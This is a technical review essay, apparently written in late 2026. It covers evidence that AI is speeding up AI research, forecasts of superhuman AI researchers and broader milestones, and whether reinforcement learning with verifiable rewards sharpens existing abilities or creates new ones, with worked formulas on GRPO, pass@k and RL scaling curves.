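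*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the public data and finds that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. A jump from a larger model would happen once, so extrapolating it would exaggerate future growth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a jump alone might fit the public models but cannot fit Anthropic's unreleased ones. dprkay accepts that the slope changed too.

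The public evidence is therefore stronger for a real acceleration than for AI as its cause. More data could help identify the cause: if Anthropic merely adopted reasoning training late, its pace of progress should level off at the new rate, whereas with a strong feedback loop it should keep rising. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* offers suggestive evidence from OpenAI. It reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But a company can write much more code without improving its models at the same rate.

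### How much faster must researchers work?

Cotra assumes that AI has doubled the overall pace and asks how much faster researchers would have to be working. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so algorithms must supply the whole increase. If compute provides a share $s$ of normal growth in effective compute (measured in logarithms) and algorithmic progress becomes $x$ times as fast, then

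$$s + (1-s)x = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

With $s$ at one third, $x$ is 2.5. With $s$ at one half, it is 3.

The second step concerns what produces better algorithms. Researchers need ideas and code, but they also need chips for experiments. Cotra gives research labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$ equal weight in a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$R = L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

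If $K$ stays on its old path, tripling the rate of discovery $R$ requires nine times the labour. The table applies both steps to three possible speed-ups. Lifland and colleagues derive the middle one, 1.7, from METR's doubling, with 80% of it attributed to AI. The last row uses METR's figure for all developers, with all of it attributed to AI.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required increase in labour |
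|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | about 3 times |

Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for this uncertainty. The required increase then grows, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra thinks labour might need to increase about tenfold. That would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which would help much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

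Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, which is close to Cotra's result but only weakly confirms it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

How much algorithmic progress must speed up to double the overall pace depends heavily on compute's share of normal growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute's share is about 59%, rather than a third to a half. Algorithms would then have to improve 3.5 times as fast, which would require twelve times as much research labour. Larger estimates of algorithmic progress lower both requirements.

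Giving labour and compute equal weights is also an assumption. If labour had a weight of 0.7, a 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up in algorithms would need only four to five times the labour. With a weight of 0.3, it would need 21 to 39 times the labour, which seems too much to expect from agents that complete about a third of the four- to eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. So either labour matters more than compute, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration, or the agents help far more with some parts of research than their average success rate suggests.

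### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If researchers cannot learn anything without running experiments, a different formula may fit better. One common alternative takes the harmonic mean of the two inputs, each measured relative to its old level. Under that formula, even unlimited labour alone could not quite double the rate of discovery, so Cotra's required 2.5-fold increase would be impossible.

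Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore reads the Anthropic result as evidence against strong bottlenecks. That follows only if AI labour caused the acceleration, which outsiders cannot check. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck a little later, and a twofold acceleration is compatible with a ceiling at three- or fourfold. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company that adds many more of them may have fewer chips left for their experiments.

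Even without a compute bottleneck, progress will not keep accelerating if good ideas become scarce quickly enough. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains a parameter that many models use for this:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

When $r$ is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. Once AI does all the research, more efficient algorithms amount to more researchers, so each round of improvement comes faster than the last if $r$ is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. For instance, if research effort doubles in a year while efficiency triples, $r$ is about 1.6. But if efficiency would have risen only 1.8-fold without larger training runs, the relevant $r$ is about 0.85, and each round would come slower than the last.

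The findings of Gundlach and colleagues matter here because compute hardly grows in an acceleration driven by software alone, so algorithms that help only at larger scale lose much of their value. Davidson replies that companies probably measure efficiency every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the figure much. With his illustrative numbers, a measured gain of about 3.3 times would shrink to 2.5 times at constant compute, lowering $r$ by roughly a quarter. He considers that a small effect, but it would bring $r$ below 1 if $r$ were only slightly above 1 to begin with. Companies could settle this by publishing how their new algorithms perform at last year's scale.

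Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Someone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration should conclude that ordinary research yields more than expected, which also makes a feedback loop somewhat more likely. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

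### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The main forecasts differ in their milestones as well as their dates.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather use only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Probably in 2027 | Pace and automation at Anthropic |
| The same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Automated research speeds later progress |
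| Forecasting Research Institute, polled April and May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | A panel's combined judgment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Transformative economic and social effects | Decades | Slow application and adoption |

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent growth in models' research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today. These methods rely heavily on Anthropic's recent data, so their agreement is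 weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If the recent acceleration in that data came from a late start in reasoning training, most of the forecast dates would move later together.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The medians assume that the milestone arrives this century. A superhuman researcher could exist long before AI beats good professionals in every office occupation, so the forecasts in the first and third rows can both be right. The second and third are much harder to reconcile. Beating the best experts at virtually everything is, if anything, a higher standard than beating good professionals in every office occupation, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds before 2028.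 The panel answered before METR published its assessment, but that report covers only one company and is unlikely to explain a two-decade difference between the forecasts.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption by people and institutions as separate stages, each with its own delays. Hospitals, banks and courts need evidence of safety, and much of what workers know is not written down for a model to learn. The gap between METR's benchmark and OpenAI's delegated work supports their argument, since it shows how much ability on tidy tasks can fail to carry over to delegated work.

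The argument for slow adoption may apply least to AI research. Developers can use their own new models as soon as they exist, and they don't need a regulator's permission to have them write code. AI research could therefore speed up years before most of the economy changes.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions, which is a reason to allow for wide errors around 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's new measurements showed faster growth (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's model was still too slow in August,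 when even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

In *A Bear Case*, published in early 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted steep diminishing returns from larger models and little benefit from reinforcement learning outside fields where answers are easy to check. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, however, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning training. The second prediction has held up better, but only partly. METR now rates one model as borderline adequate at designing evaluations, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour delegated tasks between March and October 2026. Ruthenis's broader claim that no known method leads to general human-level AI remains open.

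A more optimistic Epoch AI essay, written around the end of February 2025, overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated progress on agents. It forecast that by the end of the year the best models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 75% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The best results OpenAI and Anthropic reported were about 81% on the first and 40% on the second. The essay expected the least progress on agents, predicting that acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks would remain difficult and that another two years would probably not bring them within reach. METR's measured time horizon went from about an hour to 27 hours in 20 months.

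### Deliberate slowing as a variable

Every extrapolation so far assumes that developers keep going as fast as they can. Lifland and colleagues attach that condition to their 2027 forecast, though they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

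In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If a new generation normally takes six months and nothing useful happens during the wait, each generation would take eight to nine months. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would then double every 4.8 to 5.4 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

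A forecast also depends on whether it allows for a slowdown. Someone who sees a 60% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, should put the overall chance at 42%. Alarming forecasts make governments and companies more likely to slow development, so a forecast of an early date could prove wrong partly because they believed it.

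## Whether reasoning training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

Reasoning training may explain much of the recent acceleration in capabilities, so forecasts depend on what it adds to a model. One view, which researchers call sharpening, is that this training only makes a base model use its existing methods more reliably. The opposing view is that it can also produce abilities the base model lacked.

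### One training step in numbers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for V4's specialist models, compares each answer in a group of $G$ with the group's average. With an automatic check, the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer's advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Finally, the algorithm moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

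$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y_i$ to problem $x$. This makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a right answer becomes more probable too.

Rare successes have the largest effect. A single right answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven right answers has only +0.38. But a group with no right answer has no effect at all, and hard problems produce many such groups. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, if the model solves the problem with probability $p$ on each attempt:

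$$q = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With eight answers, the chance is 99% when $p$ is one half, 15% when $p$ is 2%, and 0.8% when $p$ is 0.1%. Problems that the base model almost never solves therefore contribute almost nothing to training, which is the simplest reason to expect sharpening. This reason isn't conclusive, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on problems of medium difficulty can make a useful step more probable on harder ones.

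### Pass@k and the crossing curves

Most of the dispute rests on one measurement. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers sample $n$ answers to each problem, where $n$ is larger than $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then calculate the share of all sets of $k$ sampled answers that include at least one correct answer, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, and average this over the problems in the benchmark.

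Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of its attempts. After training, it succeeds on 90% of its attempts at 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs one good answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check 256 answers automatically, because it finds solutions to more of the problems. We would expect the curves to cross like this if training sharpened existing abilities with some loss of variety. If training had added new solutions without losing old ones, the trained model's curve would stay higher even at large $k$.

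### The case for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such crossings in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. In mathematics, it compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

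Over one 450-step reinforcement learning run, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 10.2% to 28.3% on single attempts at unseen competition problems, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. The choice of algorithm made little difference to pass@256, which ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% across six reinforcement learning algorithms.

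On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning training solved 19 of the 30 problems when given many attempts. The base model solved those 19 and four more. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

If training only redistributes probability, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve similar results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. There are too many possible answers to compute this exactly, so the sampler approximates it. It writes a passage, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and uses the model's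 own probabilities to decide which version to keep. It attempts ten such rewrites for each 192-token passage and never checks whether the answer is right.

The table gives their single-attempt results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
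| Base model, low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from GRPO. Low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that favours more probable tokens at each step, achieved two thirds. Much of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from abilities the base model already had. However, Karan and Du compared their method with small training runs on a single set of mathematics problems, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger runs behind frontier models. Power sampling also uses about 8.8 times as many tokens for every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once.

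Single-attempt scores also exaggerate how much reasoning improves, because base models often fail for other reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses pass@k on hard problems partly because base models often make formatting errors. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run of reinforcement learning mostly improved formatting. The study also examined 29 school-level problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of them within 64 samples. A further 2,000 training steps modestly improved reasoning, raising the score from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that was lenient about format.

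### The case for expansion

Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training runs on subjects that pretraining covers well. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that longer training on more varied tasks expands the range of problems a model can solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO modified to keep the model's answers varied. The gains were clearest on logic puzzles that the starting model did badly on.

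*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the ProRL models with far more attempts per problem, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the benchmark. Four people worked on both papers. Across about 3,400 problems, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Training therefore did make some new problems solvable, but on few tasks, and the losses were larger overall. The starting model had also learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so it was not a true base model.

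The strongest evidence for expansion comes from puzzles that no model could have seen in pretraining. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a factory game where programs sort robots by coloured patterns. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO training failed too, because every answer received a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. After this warm-up, the model still wrote fully correct programs less than 1% of the time. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, accuracy barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

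This is hard to describe as making an existing ability more reliable. The starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. But the partial rewards were essential. They gave the model information that a pass-or-fail score does not contain, and many real tasks offer no partial rewards.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On well-covered tasks, the base model already succeeded given enough attempts. Standard mathematics benchmarks mostly test well-covered tasks, while the factory puzzles meet both conditions once partial rewards bring them within the model's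 reach.

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tried to create those conditions. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that a model rarely or never solved. A stronger teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the smaller model learned from the solutions before training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

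There are three problems with treating this large difference as proof that reinforcement learning creates abilities. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and the study reports no results for models trained on those solutions alone. Plain GRPO beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks for one of the five models, Qwen3-8B. Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its R1-0528-Qwen3-8B model scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, but in this study it solved none of the problems on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. The test may have cut off its long answers, in which case part of the gain could come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

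Learning from a teacher can expand the range of problems a model can solve, even without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every $k$. Wu and colleagues trained one base model in two ways on the same set of problems. With 256 samples per problem on Minerva, the base model solved 63.2%, the version trained to imitate worked solutions solved 66.9%, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 55.2%.

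### Whether a correct answer shows ability

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts, 64% within 1,024 and nearly all of them within 8,192. At 8,192 attempts, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems from 2024 and the first ProRL model solved 25. The starting model's lead is weak evidence of greater ability, because the trained model's answers were much more concentrated on a few values, which gave it fewer chances to hit the right number by luck.

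Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. The base model also overtook the trained model at large $k$ after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, and in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though it may explain much of it at very large $k$.

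Wen, Liu and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. There was little difference on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning several times for each answer, but it could have missed subtle errors or favoured the trained model's style.

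Rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning because sound reasoning produces them more often. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of a model's attempts are sound. In a large group of attempts, the average advantage is then about +1.0 for sound attempts and −0.4 for faulty ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning overall, although it also rewards faulty attempts that reach the right answer.

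That argument fails when a model can find the answer without its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut its chain of thought short at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. They also asked another model whether the reasoning alone was enough to work out the answer. Accuracy generally rose, but the effect of the reasoning on the answer fell on 19 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better.

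On those tasks, improvements in the written reasoning cannot explain the gain in accuracy. The model may have learned a shortcut or a computation that never appears in its text, and only evidence from its activations could show which. CoT-Pass@K has a related weakness, since a model can write sound reasoning that has no influence on its answer. Yu and colleagues found that a few worked examples before training, or extra rewards for reasoning that matters, largely fixed this problem.

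### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

All these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, which have since solved open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

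Some results also went against expert opinion. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof about how fast the number of operations in matrix multiplication must grow with matrix size. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, and a system that could only repeat what was probable given its training text would not have proved them wrong. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's wider sample, compared with a quarter of human results, so the successes did not come mainly from searching for them.

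These results rule out a low ceiling on what the whole system can do, but they do not show that reinforcement learning raised that ceiling. The companies also used more pretraining, better tools and large amounts of computation to search for answers. Search is especially powerful with a proof checker, which can identify a correct proof even if only one attempt succeeds. This lets a company make direct use of a model's pass@k performance.

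Sharpening alone could even account for some of the proofs. If a proof has 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete it 13% of the time. For long tasks, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can amount to giving it a new ability.

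### A definition that experiments can test

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any proof. Training therefore cannot create new abilities if "new" means that the base model could never show them, but nearly all training does if any improvement on a single attempt counts. Wu and colleagues instead use a threshold, calling a problem accessible to a model if the model's chance of producing a verified solution on one attempt exceeds a stated value.

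The threshold should reflect how many attempts someone could realistically make, and testing whether a model falls below it takes many samples. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. Cai and colleagues therefore showed that some problems became easier to solve, but not that they had been far beyond the model's ability before.

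The base model should also get a good prompt, the best available sampling method and the same number of tokens as the trained model. Otherwise, differences in formatting and sampling could be mistaken for differences in ability. The problems should be new, and either the answers should be hard to guess or someone should check the reasoning. Each skill should be tested on a group of related problems, because success on one could be luck or memory. Sun and colleagues propose testing whether a skill carries over to harder versions, to combinations with other skills and to problems that need a different kind of idea. In their simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled many harder and combined cases but mostly failed when the problem required an unfamiliar approach.

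By this standard, the factory puzzles are a new ability for any threshold above about 0.02%, but hard graph colouring is not if a user can run 2,048 attempts. A developer could settle the matter for frontier models by testing its base model and several later versions on the same newly written problems, with equal tools and computation. If training only sharpens existing abilities, the base model should catch up within a practical number of attempts. If the gap stayed open and grew with further training, reinforcement learning would be adding abilities that pretraining had not supplied.

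## How far reasoning training scales, and to which tasks

Reinforcement learning could drive progress for years even if it only sharpens what a base model can already do, as long as each increase in compute brings a worthwhile gain. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it write a longer chain of thought, or by running more attempts or agents on each task. New models often change all three, so a higher score can't be attributed to any one of them from the score alone.

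### Who pays for each gain

The developer pays for reinforcement learning once, however many people later use the model, but a longer chain of thought adds to the cost of every answer. The customer pays that added cost, or the developer does if the customer has a flat subscription.

Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, and the model uses about 10¹⁵ to write 10,000 tokens. Suppose the developer uses another tenth of the pretraining compute for reinforcement learning, and the model then needs only 10,000 tokens for problems that used to take 30,000. Each answer saves 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, so the savings equal the extra training compute after 500 million answers, or five answers per user for a service with 100 million users.

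Running more attempts or agents also multiplies the cost of each task. They can run in parallel, whereas a model has to write a chain of thought one token at a time, but someone then needs a way to pick out the good results. A proof checker can do this for proofs, but with a business plan, a person has to read the attempts or trust another model to rank them.

### A training curve with a ceiling

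Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a way to predict the result of a long training run from its early part. They describe the pass rate $R_C$, the average share of correct answers after training compute $C$, with this formula:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the final recipe, $B$ was about 2, so the model had made about 20% of its possible gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

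The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly spent training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held until 45,000. From three repeats of one run, they estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 on the curve's ceiling.

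The ceiling depended on the method. In one set-up, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the training compute. Some methods that looked best with little compute fell behind with more. Other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

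Each ceiling applies to one combination of model, data and method, and a developer who gets close to it can change the combination. The curve does not predict how high the next ceiling will be. Its predictions have also held only over a twofold to threefold increase in compute, on problems from the same collection as the training problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared this curve with a simpler formula in which scores rise by a fixed amount for every doubling of compute, with no ceiling. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics-only model's scores stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while the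 other model's levelled off as the saturating curve predicted.

Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that both formulas approximate the same training process over a limited range, so a good fit is weak evidence of where a ceiling lies. They note that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, which is consistent with either a distant ceiling or no ceiling.

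### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In *How well does RL scale* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a poor way to turn compute into ability. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, using about 100 times as much inference compute (the compute spent on answering) raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. This is roughly consistent with a later OpenAI chart, in which the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase that ended with the o3 model.

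A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. This was worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, because a tenfold increase added little to the total compute. The table uses Ord's rough figures for how much reinforcement learning three models received.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
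|---|---|---|
| 1% (o1) | 1.01 | |
| 10% (o3) | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% (xAI's Grok 4) | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

The benefit is the same in every row, but the last row costs far more than the others. Ord then considers a larger gain, the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates equate that step with 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord converts this to a million times more reinforcement learning compute, which nobody can afford once reinforcement learning already makes up half of training.

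Ord also argues that most of the early gain from reasoning models came from longer answers. In one comparison, reinforcement learning improved scores somewhat at a fixed length, but more of the gain came from the model's new ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. A preprint of the argument, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, concludes that most further gains will require many times more reasoning tokens, which will make every use much more expensive.

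The conclusion about overall progress depends on two more premises. One is that pretraining had stopped delivering improvements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an earlier essay by Ord, points out that GPT-4.5 used ten times more pretraining than GPT-4 and that OpenAI quietly retired it. The other is that customers will not pay for much more inference. Many people pay about a dollar a day for AI, and Ord doubts that most would pay more than ten dollars.

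### Replies to Ord

Commenters on Ord's essay objected that inference and training are not interchangeable. They argued that extra thinking time helps a weak model only up to a point, and that reinforcement learning raises that point, so no amount of inference would make GPT-4 as good as GPT-5. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that users still have to pay for the reasoning. Another commenter added that reinforcement learning can teach skills missing from ordinary text, so a developer might use most of its compute on it even if the general returns were poor.

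Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from a single right-or-wrong signal at the end of a long answer. One commenter replied that if this made training less efficient by a constant factor, it would shift the curve without making it flatter. Answers that grow longer during training would make it flatter, though. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. Ord accepted that this could explain part of the effect.

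The same commenter guessed that matching the effect of 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, instead of a million times more. That is still a large increase, but developers might achieve part of it by 2030. The commenter also expected better training data to improve the returns.

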